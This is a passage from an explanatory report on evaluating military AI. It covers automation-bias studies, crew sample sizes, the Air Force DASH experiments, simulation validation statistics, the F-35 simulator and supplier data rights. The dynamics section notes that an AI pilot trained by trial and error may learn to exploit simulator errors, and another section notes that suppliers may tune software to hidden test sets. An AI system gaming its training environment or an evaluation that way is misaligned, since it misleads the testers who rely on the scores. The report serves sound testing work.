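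The largest experiment on a military task used civilians. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) surveyed about 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants judged whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or to an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they identified ten partly hidden aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing and training.

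Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. The researchers also scored each person's knowledge of, familiarity with and experience using AI. Using a statistical model, they estimated the chance of switching after AI advice at 20% for people with the lowest scores, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people rely on it too readily, while more knowledge makes them careful again. But three-quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the 16% estimate is based on relatively few people.

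The description of the adviser also affected how often people switched. When Horowitz and Kahn called the adviser well tested, people switched most often for the human analyst, but when they called it unfinished, people switched more often for the AI. Because one sentence in a briefing can change how much people rely on an aid, testers need to brief every crew in the same words.

The main outcome, switching, is an imperfect measure of automation bias because it includes switches to correct advice as well as to incorrect advice. On average, participants got 2.65 of the 5 practice identifications right, barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have little reason to reject advice. They also gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, whereas the battery's crew sees the label first. A trained crew that has used the same classifier every day for six months may well behave differently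 from the civilians in the study, although Horowitz and Kahn argue that identifying aircraft is a job for fairly junior personnel and that there is no reason to expect soldiers to do it differently.

People can also rely on AI too little. Participants in an online fact-checking experiment, a civilian task, did so mainly because they overestimated their own judgement (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026). But they also made less effort when the AI was confident. If crews behave the same way, the battery's most dangerous errors are wrong labels with a confidence of 0.97, because operators are least likely to check those.

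### How many crews a test needs

Suppose the testers want to know whether a mass attack makes crews more likely to approve a wrong shot. Each crew meets one planted error. They expect 10% of crews to approve the shot in a quiet scenario and want to detect a rise to 30% in a busy one. They accept a 5% risk of reporting a difference when none exists (the 5% level) and want an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real (80% power). With p₁ = 0.1, p₂ = 0.3 and p̄ = 0.2, the average of the two, the usual formula for the number of crews in each condition is:

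n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The first square root is √0.32 = 0.566 and the second is √0.30 = 0.548, so n = (1.109 + 0.460)² / 0.04 ≈ 61.5. The testers need 62 crews per condition, or 124 crews and 248 operators in total. Detecting a smaller rise, from 10% to 20%, would take 199 crews per condition.

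Few programmes can find that many people. Helmer and colleagues say testers might get tens of participants at best for most systems, while AI usually needs very many test runs. With 10 crews per condition, the chance of detecting the rise from 10% to 30% is below 20%. Even if 10% of all crews would approve the wrong shot, there is a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that none of the 10 crews tested would do so, and a report of "no wrong approvals" would look like proof of safety.

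Testers can reduce the number of crews they need in two ways. The first is to plant five errors for every crew. If a crew that misses one is somewhat more likely to miss the next (a correlation of 0.3), the five errors give about as much information as 2.3 independent ones, and the test needs about 28 crews per condition. The second is to have the same crews work in both scenarios. If 22% of crews would fail only in the busy scenario, 2% only in the quiet one and 8% in both, about 45 crews are enough for the whole experiment. With either method, later errors are less of a surprise, because a crew that has caught one wrong label will watch for another.

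### The DASH experiments

The US Air Force has run several rounds of an experiment called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Software teams spend two weeks in Las Vegas building AI tools for air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons from a control room. The battle managers try the tools in simulated battles. The Air Force divides command and control into 52 decisions, and each of the 2025 rounds dealt with one.

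The first round took place in April 2025 with US and Canadian operators, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*. Edwards (2025) reported in *Air Force Completes 1st Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming Experiment* that its subject was the "perceived actionable entity", which is roughly something the operators notice that may call for action.

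In the second round, in July 2025, operators had to choose the best available weapon for a target, using tools built by six companies and one military team. The official account, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (U.S. Department of War, the newer secondary name of the Department of Defense, 2025), reports that the machines made recommendations in under ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as people working alone, with comparable accuracy. A single change to one company's algorithm would have raised its share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%.

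A reporter watched part of that round for DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025). The tools ran in 45-minute simulations, often with developers sitting next to the operators. One airman said the task took about ten minutes without AI and was much faster with it. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, said the machines made recommendations 16 times faster. A captain who took part said the tools also produced inaccurate results and sometimes failed to recognise a message.

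Two of the companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems in an hour. Each problem had about 300 options, far too many for the operators to read, so they depended on the software's ranking. Generating many options quickly helps only if the good ones are ranked near the top, and the published figures don't measure that.

The third round, in September 2025, added British operators and the harder task of planning whole courses of action, such as a strike with its refuelling, jamming and reconnaissance. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), an account by an Air Force public affairs office, reports that the machines produced plans in under a minute, while people typically took about 19 minutes. It also reports that 97% of the best system's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the people's plans.

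This compares the best machine with typical people. Henley doesn't report who judged the plans, or whether the judges knew which ones came from a machine. The human score may also be low because the weapons were unfamiliar. In the second round, a battle manager told DefenseScoop that he lacked the training to fully use other services' systems. The simulation could not fully include weather, so staff added it by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed.

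The published results also omit the most important figure for a human-machine team, which is how often operators accepted bad recommendations. The second round compared people alone with people using the tools, but the accuracy figures published for both rounds describe either the software or the people.

In May 2026 the Air Force connected three tools from different developers. The first identified possible targets, the second matched weapons to them and the third planned courses of action. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) reports that the data analysis was still under way, and gives no error figures. Errors could accumulate along such a chain. If each tool is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right only 73% of the time. One captain said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for a single tasking a week earlier,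 and could now do five or six in that time. Some of that gain may have come from the team's week of practice.

The Air Force announced another round in September 2026, with a Space Force officer leading the crew. Henley writes in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that the organisers compared runs with and without the companies' software, and that the scenarios included mid-run changes to the rules of engagement. The laboratory's lead for the experiment said that a well-designed team can free up an operator's attention, but Henley gives no figures for workload, speed or errors. Operators and developers saw the measurements for each run immediately. This feedback is useful for improving the software, but the crew also learns from it between the runs that the testers want to compare.

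None of these accounts gives the number of operators, and most of the figures come from the organisation that ran the experiments. The series makes sense as developmental testing, because operators find faults while the developers can still fix them easily, but it is much weaker evidence of how a typical crew would perform with a finished tool.

### A standard harness for comparing teams

DASH staff built their own set-up for each kind of decision. In March 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the US armed forces, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked companies for a more general *evaluation harness*, software that connects any supplier's AI to the same tests and scores it in the same way. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’* (2026) calls the programme MYSTIC DEPOT.

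The harness would have five main parts: a connection to the AI model, an engine that runs the tests, a scoring system, a reporting layer, and continuous monitoring that tests new models as they arrive. It would have to work on both unclassified and classified networks, and on computers with no outside connection. The unit also wanted reproducible simulations of overloaded operations and failing networks, automated attacks on the AI, and tests that suppliers could not easily game.

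The officials asked for comparisons of human-only, AI-only and combined performance because they wanted to know whether teams achieve better mission outcomes "than either humans or AI alone", as Peck reported in *Military Times*. According to DefenseScoop, subject matter experts would review these scenarios to assess workload, usability and mission performance. Expert review costs less than an experiment, but an expert's opinion of how hard a console is to use can't replace measurements from the soldiers who will use it. A harness can repeat AI-only runs with almost no extra effort, but each human run takes an operator's time.

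Companies had until 24 March 2026 to respond. The Defense Innovation Unit does not appear to have announced a winner by early October 2026.

### Computer models of operators

When crews are scarce, testers can simulate them. The US Army's Improved Performance Research Integration Tool, or IMPRINT, represents a mission as a network of tasks. For each task, an analyst enters who does it, how long it takes, how often it succeeds, what happens if it fails, and how much it demands of the operator's sight, hearing, thinking and movement. The program simulates the mission many times, drawing a random duration and outcome for each task. It calculates how long the mission takes, how often the mission succeeds, and when an operator has too much to do at once. The analyst can also add heat, lack of sleep or protective clothing, which slow some tasks and cause more errors in others.

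For the battery, the analyst might enter an average of 2 seconds to read a label, 3 to open the flight list, 4 to compare it with the track and 1.5 to approve or refuse the shot. At 10.5 seconds per track, the crew would need 42 seconds to check four drones that arrive together, but it has only 40. The army would learn, before building a console, that a crew cannot check four tracks properly in time. Moving the flight list to the main screen would save 3 seconds per track and cut the total to 30 seconds.

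The model is much less useful for questions about trust. To predict how often a crew will shoot down a friendly drone, the analyst has to enter the probability that an operator opens the flight list when the AI displays a wrong label with a confidence of 0.83. As with any scripted crew, the prediction is only as accurate as that probability. Analysts can take the probabilities for familiar tasks, such as reading a dial, from decades of measurements, but there are no measurements for a new kind of AI error until real operators have encountered it.

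Helmer and colleagues consider good simulation of human-machine teams highly desirable but say that no validated version is available yet. A reasonable compromise is to measure how a few dozen crews behave, add that behaviour to the model, and then simulate thousands of missions under similar conditions. If an update changes the classifier's typical mistakes, the testers would have to bring crews back, because operators may react differently to the new mistakes.

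### When nobody can die

A crew in a simulator knows that its decisions won't kill anyone, which may change how it behaves. Horowitz and Kahn cite research in which people became more cautious about algorithms as the stakes of a decision rose, so a crew in combat might check more labels than it did in the test. Horowitz and Kahn also expect time pressure to increase automation bias, and an operator who fears for his life may feel more time pressure than any simulator can create. The test could therefore overstate or understate the number of wrong shots.

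Some simulator results don't depend much on fear. An operator who needs 10.5 seconds to check a track and has 5 will not manage it in combat either. Failures in the simulator are more informative than successes, because a crew that copes in a quiet room may still fail under fire.

Defenders of these experiments can also point out that testers mostly want to compare designs. If crews approve half as many wrong shots with the flight list on the main screen, the new layout is probably better in combat too, even if both error rates change. This reasoning fails when stress affects the two layouts differently. Frightened people tend to concentrate on the centre of a display, so a warning in the corner that works well in the laboratory might be much less useful in combat.

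Testers can raise the stakes somewhat by having commanders watch the runs or count them towards a crew's qualification, and they can add noise, heat and lost sleep. Live exercises involve real aircraft and the risk of a real accident. Testers can check the simulator directly by comparing how the same crews behave in both settings. If crews open the flight list in 80% of cases in the simulator and 60% in a live exercise, the testers know the direction and rough size of the simulator's error.

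Simulations also lack the boredom of real duty, which may distort the results as much as the absence of fear does. Soldiers who report to a simulator expect an attack within the hour, whereas a crew at a real airfield may see only birds for months. By the time the first hostile label appears, the crew may have stopped checking labels. Testers could approximate this boredom with a 12-hour watch containing a single planted error, but each watch would produce only one observation. With 62 crews in each of two conditions, the experiment would take 1,488 hours of simulator time.

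## Checking that a simulation can be trusted

A scripted crew, a radar model and a simulated drone are all approximations, and an error in any of them can change a test result without anyone noticing. Engineers therefore test the simulator as well as the AI system.

*Verification* checks that the program does what its designers intended. In clear air, the strength of a radar echo falls with the fourth power of distance, so a drone twice as far away returns a sixteenth of the echo. If a programmer for the invented counter-drone battery types a square instead of a fourth power, the simulated radar will detect distant drones far too easily. A reviewer can find this mistake by comparing the code with the design, without measurements from a real radar.

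*Validation* checks how closely the simulation matches the real world for a stated use. Even with the right exponent, the battery's simulator may be wrong about drones that fly low, because real echoes also bounce off the ground, making the signal fade in and out. The code then correctly implements an incomplete theory, and only measurements from a real radar will show the error.

*Accreditation* is the official decision that a simulation may be used for a stated purpose. DOT&E, the Pentagon office that oversees operational testing, requires the agency running a test to set the acceptance criteria and accredit the simulation, so a developer's assurance that the simulator works is not enough. The Department of Defense's *DoDM 5000.102* (2024) sets out the accreditation procedures for operational tests and for live-fire tests, in which testers attack a system with real munitions to see how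 well it survives.

### From intended use to decision

Much of the American method comes from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research organisation that advises the Pentagon. Wojton, Avery and colleagues (2019), in *Handbook on Statistical Design and Analysis*, wrote its guide to validating simulations with data. The newer Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation for Test and Evaluation Guidebook* (2025) adopts the handbook's nine steps and adds later techniques. For the battery, the main steps would look like this:

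1. *State the intended use.* "Testing the battery" is too vague. "Estimating how often the battery destroys a single drone flying at 20 to 50 metres per second, in no more than light rain" tells everyone what the simulator has to get right.
2. *Choose the real-world data.* The testers plan 20 live shots at target drones and record each one with the same measurements that the simulator produces.
3. *Set the tolerated error.* If commanders would deploy a battery that succeeds 80% of the time but not one that succeeds 70% of the time, a prediction of 90% can be wrong by 10 percentage points but not by 20. The testers fix this number before they see the results, or they will be tempted to tolerate whatever error they find.
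4. *Compare.* The testers run the simulator under the conditions of the live shots and analyse the differences.
5. *Record the limits.* No live shot took place in moderate rain or against eight drones at once, so the report states that nobody has checked the simulator there.
6. *Decide.* The test agency accredits the simulator for the stated use, accredits it for a narrower one, or sends it back.

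In practice, testers repeat this cycle several times. They run the simulator before the live test to find out which conditions change its output most, and use their few live shots to test those conditions. If the live results disagree with the simulator's, the developers correct the simulator. They then need new live data to check it, because a simulator that they have adjusted to fit 20 shots will match those 20.

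The Department of Defense prefers to validate a simulation by comparing specific measures that strongly affect mission success, such as the range at which an aircraft is detected. It advises against using overall mission success, which is too uncertain to estimate from a few live tests.

For some uses there is no live data. The guidebook distinguishes *statistical uncertainty*, which comes from chance, from *knowledge uncertainty*, which comes from missing information, such as the unknown performance of a foreign weapon. Repeating the same test helps testers estimate the effects of chance but does not show how the foreign weapon performs. Without that information, testers have to rely on expert judgement, and the Department asks them to record the judgement and the reasons for it.

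### Valid for one question, invalid for another

Suppose the battery's simulator models the interceptor's flight very well but uses a crude scripted crew that always decides in six seconds. An engineer can use it to find out whether a faster interceptor would hit more drones, but not to estimate how often soldiers shoot down friendly aircraft. A simulator with a realistic console and an oversimplified radar may be good enough for measuring how long operators take to read a label, but the classifier's accuracy in it is weak evidence of its accuracy in the field.

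The Department therefore accredits simulations for specific uses. In operational testing, a simulation accredited for one purpose must go through the process again for another. Testers can reuse the earlier evidence and concentrate on what has changed. The US Army also lets officials accredit a simulation for a class of applications, which saves work but assumes that the uses within the class are alike.

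How strict the check should be also depends on what the simulation is used for. According to the National Academies' *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1998), a simulation needs more validation for designing a test than for training, and still more when its results count towards the evaluation. For example, a simulated drone that is a little too slow may still teach trainees the right lesson, but it will give the wrong result in a test that counts how many drones the crew stops.

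Visual detail is a poor guide to whether a simulation can be trusted. Drawing every leaf on the trees around the airfield would not change the input to the battery's classifier, which comes from a radar model that may treat the whole wood as one flat surface. A simulator with plain grey graphics and accurate radar echoes would be a better test. Even for an AI that uses cameras, images that look real to a person may lack the sensor noise and compression errors that affect the AI.

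Physical detail can also mislead. A model of wind around each hangar needs the shape of every building and the wind speed at many points. If nobody has measured these, the detail is guesswork. The Department notes that large mission-level simulations, which combine many smaller models, have the uncertainties of all of them.

### Twenty live shots

The battery's simulator predicts that 90% of shots will succeed. The testers have run it tens of thousands of times, so chance hardly affects this figure. They then fire 20 live interceptors, and 15 succeed.

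Suppose a simulator predicts that 90% of shots will succeed, but only 15 of 20 independent test shots do. If the true rate is 90%, the probability of exactly k successes is C(20, k) × 0.9ᵏ × 0.1²⁰⁻ᵏ, where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose which k shots succeed. Adding this up for every k from 0 to 15 gives 0.043, so a result this low would occur only about 4% of the time. This is below the usual 5% threshold, so the testers reject the prediction. They may still have been unlucky, but the simulator is probably too optimistic.

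Now suppose that 17 of the 20 shots succeed. If the true success rate is 90%, the probability of 17 or fewer successes is 32%, so the result is consistent with the prediction. But if the true rate is 70%, the probability of 17 or more successes is still 11%, so the result is consistent with that rate too. The commanders would deploy the battery if the rate were 90% but not if it were 70%, and they can't determine which it is from these 20 shots.

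The standard *hypothesis test* starts by assuming that simulation and reality agree, then looks for evidence that they don't. A small amount of data seldom provides much evidence of disagreement, so a programme that fires fewer live shots makes its simulator more likely to pass. The Department's guidebook warns that such a test can't prove agreement.

An *equivalence test* reverses the burden of proof by assuming that the error exceeds the tolerance and requiring evidence that it doesn't. For the battery, the testers must show that the true rate is above 80%. Getting 19 successes in 20 shots would not be enough, since a battery with a rate of exactly 80% does at least that well 7% of the time. They would need 20 out of 20, which a battery with a true rate of 90% achieves 12% of the time. To have an 80% chance of passing a simulator whose prediction is right, they would need about 83 live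 shots.

Few armies will fire 83 interceptors to check a simulator, but they can at least report the range of success rates that fits the data. With 17 successes in 20, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 66%, and a commander can do more with that number than with "no significant difference".

Very large samples cause the reverse problem. With 10,000 live shots and a success rate of 89%, the difference from 90% would be statistically significant, although it is well within the tolerated 10 points.

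### Comparing times, distributions and conditions

A human-in-the-loop simulator produces far fewer runs than a constructive one, so chance affects the simulated results as well as the live ones. If each run either succeeds or fails, testers can use *Fisher's exact test*. It treats the total numbers of successes and failures as fixed and calculates the probability of each way of dividing them between simulation and reality. The guidebook's example has 8 successes in 22 simulated runs and 1 in 4 live ones, or 36% against 25%. (The guidebook prints other percentages because it divides successes by failures.) The test shows no evidence of a difference. But with nine successes in total, it would have shown one only if all four live runs had succeeded, so four live runs provide very little check on the simulation.

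Other results are measurements, such as the time a crew takes to decide. Suppose 1,000 simulated runs with a scripted crew have an average of 30 seconds and a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, of 6. Twenty live runs have an average of 34 seconds and a standard deviation of 8. The *t-test* divides the difference between the averages by its uncertainty:

T = (30 − 34) / √(6²/1000 + 8²/20) = −4 / 1.80 = −2.22

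With this much data, the threshold at the 5% level is about 2.09 in either direction, so the scripted crew is too fast. Whether a difference of four seconds matters depends on how much error is tolerated, but it matters a good deal to a crew that has only 40 seconds.

The t-test compares only averages. If live crews also averaged 30 seconds but ranged from 10 to 50, it would show no difference, even though some of them would miss the deadline. The *Kolmogorov–Smirnov test* compares the whole distributions. It compares the shares of simulated and live runs that finished by each possible time, and uses the largest gap between them. With m simulated and n live runs, the gap is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 1.358 × √((m + n)/(mn)). For 1,000 and 20 runs, that is 31 percentage points. If the largest gap is at 35 seconds, when 80% of the simulated crews and 55% of the live ones have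 decided, the gap of 25 points is not significant. The t-test detected the difference in averages with the same number of runs, because comparing averages takes less data than comparing whole distributions.

All these methods can fail badly if testers pool different conditions. Suppose the simulator predicts 80% success in both dry weather and rain, and the live battery succeeds in 20 of 20 shots in dry weather and 12 of 20 in rain. Overall it succeeds in 32 of 40, or 80%, so the simulator looks accurate even though it is wrong in both conditions. McGinnity, Freeman and Dickinson (2015) warned in *Best Practices for Statistically Validating Modeling and Simulation (M&S) Tools* that simple comparisons average over conditions this way and hide where a model fails.

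The remedy is a *regression*, a formula fitted to the simulated and live results together. It includes the weather, the other factors, and the source of each result (simulator or reality). If the effect of rain depends on the source, the simulator models rain incorrectly. In a similar approach, analysts fit one statistical model to the live data and another to the simulated data, then check whether the two differ. Metts and Miller (2023) developed a test for this in *Development of Wald-Type and Score-Type Statistical Tests to Compare Live Test Data*.

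When there are too few live shots for a regression, testers can compare simulation with reality separately in each condition and combine the results. Each comparison yields a *p-value*, the probability of a difference at least this large if simulation and reality agree. Suppose three conditions have p-values of 0.10, 0.08 and 0.12, none of which is below the 5% threshold. Fisher's combined test adds up their natural logarithms and multiplies the sum by −2, which gives 13.9. If the comparisons are independent and the simulator is right in all three conditions, a total at least that high would occur only 3% of the time.

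The 2025 guidebook also covers *predicted probability validation*, which suits a simulator that predicts a separate chance of success for each live shot. The simulator is well calibrated if, for example, about 40% of the shots it rates at 40% succeed. It discriminates well if it rates the shots that succeed higher than the shots that fail. The *Brier score* combines both properties by averaging (p − y)² over all shots, where p is the predicted probability and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Lower scores are better, and rating every shot at 0.5 scores 0.25. A simulator that rates all 20 shots at 0.9, of which 17 succeed, scores 0.13. One that rates the 17 successes at 0.95 and the three failures at 0.4 scores 0.03. The second simulator would be much more useful to the battery, because it predicts which shots will fail.

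Another addition is the *Model Validation Level*, a single score from 0 to 9. It combines how well simulation and reality agree, how much of the intended range of conditions the comparison covers, and how authoritative the comparison data are. Expert judgement has an authority of 1, a live test of the system 8, and data from real operations 9. A simulator can't score higher than the authority of its best source. The Department recommends the score as a quick way to follow a model's progress, alongside more specific methods. On its own, it has the same weakness as the pooled 80%, since a middling score could mean that a simulator is moderately accurate in all conditions, or that it is very accurate in dry weather and very inaccurate in rain.

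### The F-35 Joint Simulation Environment

The F-35 fighter is the best-documented recent case of a major weapon that needed an accredited simulator to finish its operational test. In that simulator, the Joint Simulation Environment at a naval air station in Maryland, real pilots in simulated cockpits fly missions together against simulated aircraft and air defences. They fly a software model of the F-35, which the programme calls the "F-35-in-a-box".

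The test plan required 64 trials in the simulator, or 42% of all mission trials. DOT&E's review for fiscal year 2022, *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, lists 11 trials of defence against enemy aircraft, 22 of defence against cruise missiles, and 31 that combined attacks on aircraft, ground targets and air defences. These trials needed dense, layered defences with the latest enemy systems, which the outdoor test ranges didn't have.

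The main scored outdoor flights began in December 2018 and the last missile trial took place in June 2021, but the simulator was still not ready. In October 2022 the team still had to fix two faults before the simulator trials, and the accreditation authority rated 74% of the evidence packages for individual components as likely to pass. The team was then validating the simulator as a whole to make sure that the models interacted correctly. The programme expected to finish in August 2023, but DOT&E considered the date at risk because validation would probably uncover more faults.

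After the accreditation, pilots completed the last trials on 21 September 2023. Such trials are supposed to inform the decision to build a fighter in quantity, but by then manufacturers had been producing the aircraft for nearly thirteen years and had built more than 900. DOT&E sent its classified report in February 2024, and the Pentagon approved full-rate production in March. Because the results are classified, outsiders can't check how closely the simulator matched the live flights.

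Even with more time, the simulator would have been hardest to validate for the threats it was built to simulate, because the programme could not stage them outdoors. It therefore had no live trials of its own to compare with those simulations. The programme could check the aircraft model against real flights, but the models of the newest enemy systems depended on intelligence and expert judgement.

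The accreditation also did not last, because the next round of trials needs a new aircraft model to match newer software. DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, the review for fiscal year 2024, gives fiscal year 2026 as the planned date for a new accreditation. A year later, DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II* put the date at early fiscal year 2027, which began on 1 October 2026. DOT&E also called it unacceptable that the programme had a contract for only one more aircraft model after the release due the following year. The programme office said it would order more as its upgrade plan matured.

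DOT&E's reports on the aircraft itself show why an old simulation model can't replace a new one. In fiscal year 2025, testers wrote 17 deficiency reports on the newer software, many of them about functions that had worked in earlier versions. A simulator with the earlier model would have shown those functions working.

The F-35 trials are not evidence that the same method would work for a learned AI, because they tested a crewed aircraft. They do give an idea of how long accreditation can take. Engineers started to integrate the new aircraft model in August 2024 and expected it to be accredited more than two years later, whereas developers might retrain the battery's classifier every month.

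### Where simulation and reality diverge for learned components

The *reality gap* is the difference between how a system behaves in simulation and how it behaves in the real world. Every simulated system has one, but it is harder to find when the system has a learned component. If a conventional tracking program uses only speed and echo strength, testers know that the simulator must reproduce those two accurately. Nobody knows which details of the radar model matter to the battery's classifier.

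**Sensor rendering** means producing artificial sensor data. A real drone's spinning rotors add a faint flutter to its radar echo, while a bird's wings add a slower and less regular one. If the simulator gives every drone exactly the same flutter and gives birds none, the classifier can separate the two perfectly and will score better than it would outdoors. The simulated score can also be too low. A classifier trained on real recordings, in which birds' echoes flutter irregularly, may label the simulator's birds as drones because their echoes have no flutter.

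Camera images raise similar problems. Computer graphics tend to have clean edges and even lighting, while real cameras have dirty lenses, blur and glare.

**Dynamics** are the rules for how things move. Small errors in the dynamics grow during a run. If the simulator leaves out a gust that accelerates a drone sideways by 1 metre per second squared, the simulated drone is 12.5 metres out of place after 5 seconds and 50 metres after 10. The AI then receives different input and makes different decisions, which move the run further from reality. These errors are more dangerous when an AI has learned to steer by trial and error inside the simulator, because it may have learned to exploit them. If simulated aircraft lose too little speed in tight turns, an AI pilot trained in the simulator will turn tightly all the time. Flight tests are one way to catch this.

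**Timing** is easy to overlook. In the field, a radar report takes time to cross the network and the classifier takes time to process it. If the total delay is 0.4 seconds, a drone flying at 50 metres per second is 20 metres from where the console shows it. The delay also varies, because the processor may have to handle eight tracks at once in a hot shelter, and reports may arrive out of order. A simulator that runs on a powerful office computer and delivers every message on time and in order gives the system an easier task than it would face in the field.

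**Running faster than real time** makes the timing problem worse. Suppose the classifier needs 0.05 seconds per update and the simulator runs at 100 times real speed. While the classifier works, 5 simulated seconds pass and the drone flies 250 metres. To avoid this, programmers stop the simulated clock until the classifier has finished, but then the classifier seems to answer instantly. Testers can correct this by measuring the delays on the field computer and adding them to the simulated clock.

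Programmers also speed up a simulation by calculating positions less often, which can change results. If an interceptor and a drone approach each other at 200 metres per second and the program updates every tenth of a second, the distance between them changes by 20 metres between updates. An interceptor that has to pass within 5 metres of its target may do so between two updates, so the log records a miss where there should be a hit. The program can calculate the closest approach between updates, but each such shortcut needs its own check. Testers can repeat a sample of the fast runs at normal speed with more frequent updates and see whether the outcomes change.

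The most direct way to check a simulation used to test a learned component is to compare the component's outputs on real and simulated data. For a classifier that identifies drones from radar data, testers fly a drone carrying a GPS logger past the real radar, then enter the recorded path and weather into the simulator. They run the classifier on both sets of radar data. If it labels the real track "hostile drone" with a confidence of 0.71 and the simulated one with 0.97, the radar model lacks something that the classifier uses, even if an engineer can't see any difference between the two recordings.

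This comparison covers only the flights that the testers recorded, and it is valid for only one version of the classifier. A retrained version may respond to a feature of the echo that the old one ignored and that the simulator has always reproduced incorrectly. The testers can rerun the comparison on the same recordings in minutes, but they will need new flights whenever the enemy starts to use a different drone.

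## Simulation at each stage of development and purchase

An army considering the hypothetical counter-drone battery has to decide whether it needs one, which supplier to choose, whether the prototype is safe to try outdoors, whether to order hundreds, and whether to install each software update. These decisions need different simulations, partly because there is no battery to test at the start.

| Stage | Simulation | What it produces | Decision |
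|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | Constructive, with assumed performance | Required radar range, crew size, number of interceptors | Whether to start a programme, and what to ask for |
| Competition | Every supplier's software in the same scenarios | Comparable scores and failures | Who gets the contract |
| Prototype | Software on ordinary computers, then on field hardware, then live equipment with simulated targets | Faults, delays, differences from the model | Whether to go on to a riskier test |
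| Operational test | Typical crews in an accredited simulator, alongside live trials | Estimates of mission success and of harm | Whether to buy in quantity |
| Production | Standard inputs played into each delivered unit | Units that differ from the tested one | Whether to accept delivery |
| Software update | Earlier runs repeated, plus new scenarios | New failures and repaired ones | Whether to install the update |

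### Concept

At the concept stage, analysts write down the performance they expect from each part, then simulate the consequences. Suppose the army wants a battery that can handle eight drones arriving together at 50 metres per second, and a crew needs 10.5 seconds to check each track properly. Eight tracks take 84 seconds, and classification and launch add 20. The radar therefore has to detect the drones 104 seconds before they arrive, at 5.2 kilometres instead of 3. If the designers put the flight list on the main screen, each check takes 7.5 seconds and 4 kilometres is enough. The army can then compare the price of a better radar with the price of a better screen.

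These figures are all assumptions, so knowing how much the answer depends on each one is often more useful than the answer itself. Here, one extra second per track adds 400 metres to the required radar range. The army should therefore time a few soldiers using a mock-up before it writes the requirement.

### Competition between suppliers

Once suppliers have software, the buyer can run all of it through the same scenarios. DARPA did this in the AlphaDogfight trials, inviting eight companies to build AI pilots and running a series of knockout tournaments, according to *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024). The simulator modelled how an F-16 flies. In practice matches, the AI pilots flew against one another, expert human pilots, and opponents that DARPA supplied, including one that behaved like a cruise missile, according to *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning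 for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021). This variety matters because an AI pilot that has practised against only one style of flying may lose to another.

A knockout tournament is a poor basis for a purchase, though it makes a good public demonstration. If a supplier's AI has a 60% chance of winning any single match, it has only a 22% chance of winning three in a row. A buyer learns more by having every entrant fly every scenario many times.

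The buyer also has to keep some scenarios secret, or suppliers will tune their software to them. The Department of Defense's manual for operational tests divides data into four sets. Developers fit the model to *training data* and adjust its settings with *validation data*. They share a *test set* with the testers so that both sides measure the model in the same way. The testers keep an *independent test set* to themselves. It has no examples in common with the other sets, and it includes faulty inputs and conditions that were not in the training data.

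For the battery, the testers might give suppliers 200 simulated attacks and hold back another 300. A classifier that scores 96% on the shared attacks and 81% on the hidden ones has probably been fitted too closely to the shared attacks. The hidden set becomes less useful if suppliers can resubmit every week and see their new score, because they will gradually tune their software to the hidden attacks without ever seeing them.

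### The right to run the supplier's software

Testers can run the real software only if the contract lets them, and the buyer has most bargaining power before it signs. The Department therefore wants test organisations to help programme managers write the contract. It lists several kinds of access to ask for:

- the models, including their structure and trained parameters;
- the training and validation data, and the settings that developers used in training;
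- the developer's computing environment and its record of software versions;
- documents on safety and on the reliability of software and hardware;
- *emulations*, programs that imitate a piece of equipment, and the documents that specify how components exchange messages.

Testers who have a compiled program and the message formats can connect the battery's classifier to their own radar model and run it, much as researchers did with ACAS X. They also need the training data to tell whether the hidden attacks are new to the classifier, and the version records to be sure that the launcher runs the software that passed.

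A buyer without any of these rights has to write a stand-in, which can match the real system's accuracy and still behave quite differently. Suppose the real classifier labels 90% of drones correctly because it always recognises nine types and never the tenth. A programmer imitates it with a stand-in that has a 10% chance of mislabelling each drone, independently of the others. In attacks by eight drones of the same type, the stand-in gets all eight wrong once in 100 million attacks, while the real classifier does so in one attack out of ten if each type is equally common.

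Government buyers sometimes forget to secure the rights they need. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined 13 AI acquisitions at four federal agencies. Biometric Update's *GAO warns federal AI procurement is repeating the same mistakes* reports that the six main difficulties included data and intellectual property rights, early testing and continuous evaluation. The federal disaster agency could not share some of a mapping model's outputs with its partners because it had not obtained the rights when it awarded the contract. That case involved a civilian agency and a model's outputs, but an army would face the same problem if it wanted a supplier's trained parameters three years after signing a contract that did not secure the rights to them.

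Suppliers can fairly object to handing over the trained parameters, which may be the most valuable thing they own. One compromise is to run the software on a sealed computer from which neither side can copy anything. This protects the supplier's model and the buyer's hidden scenarios, but testers can't look inside the model to find out why it failed.

### From software to hardware

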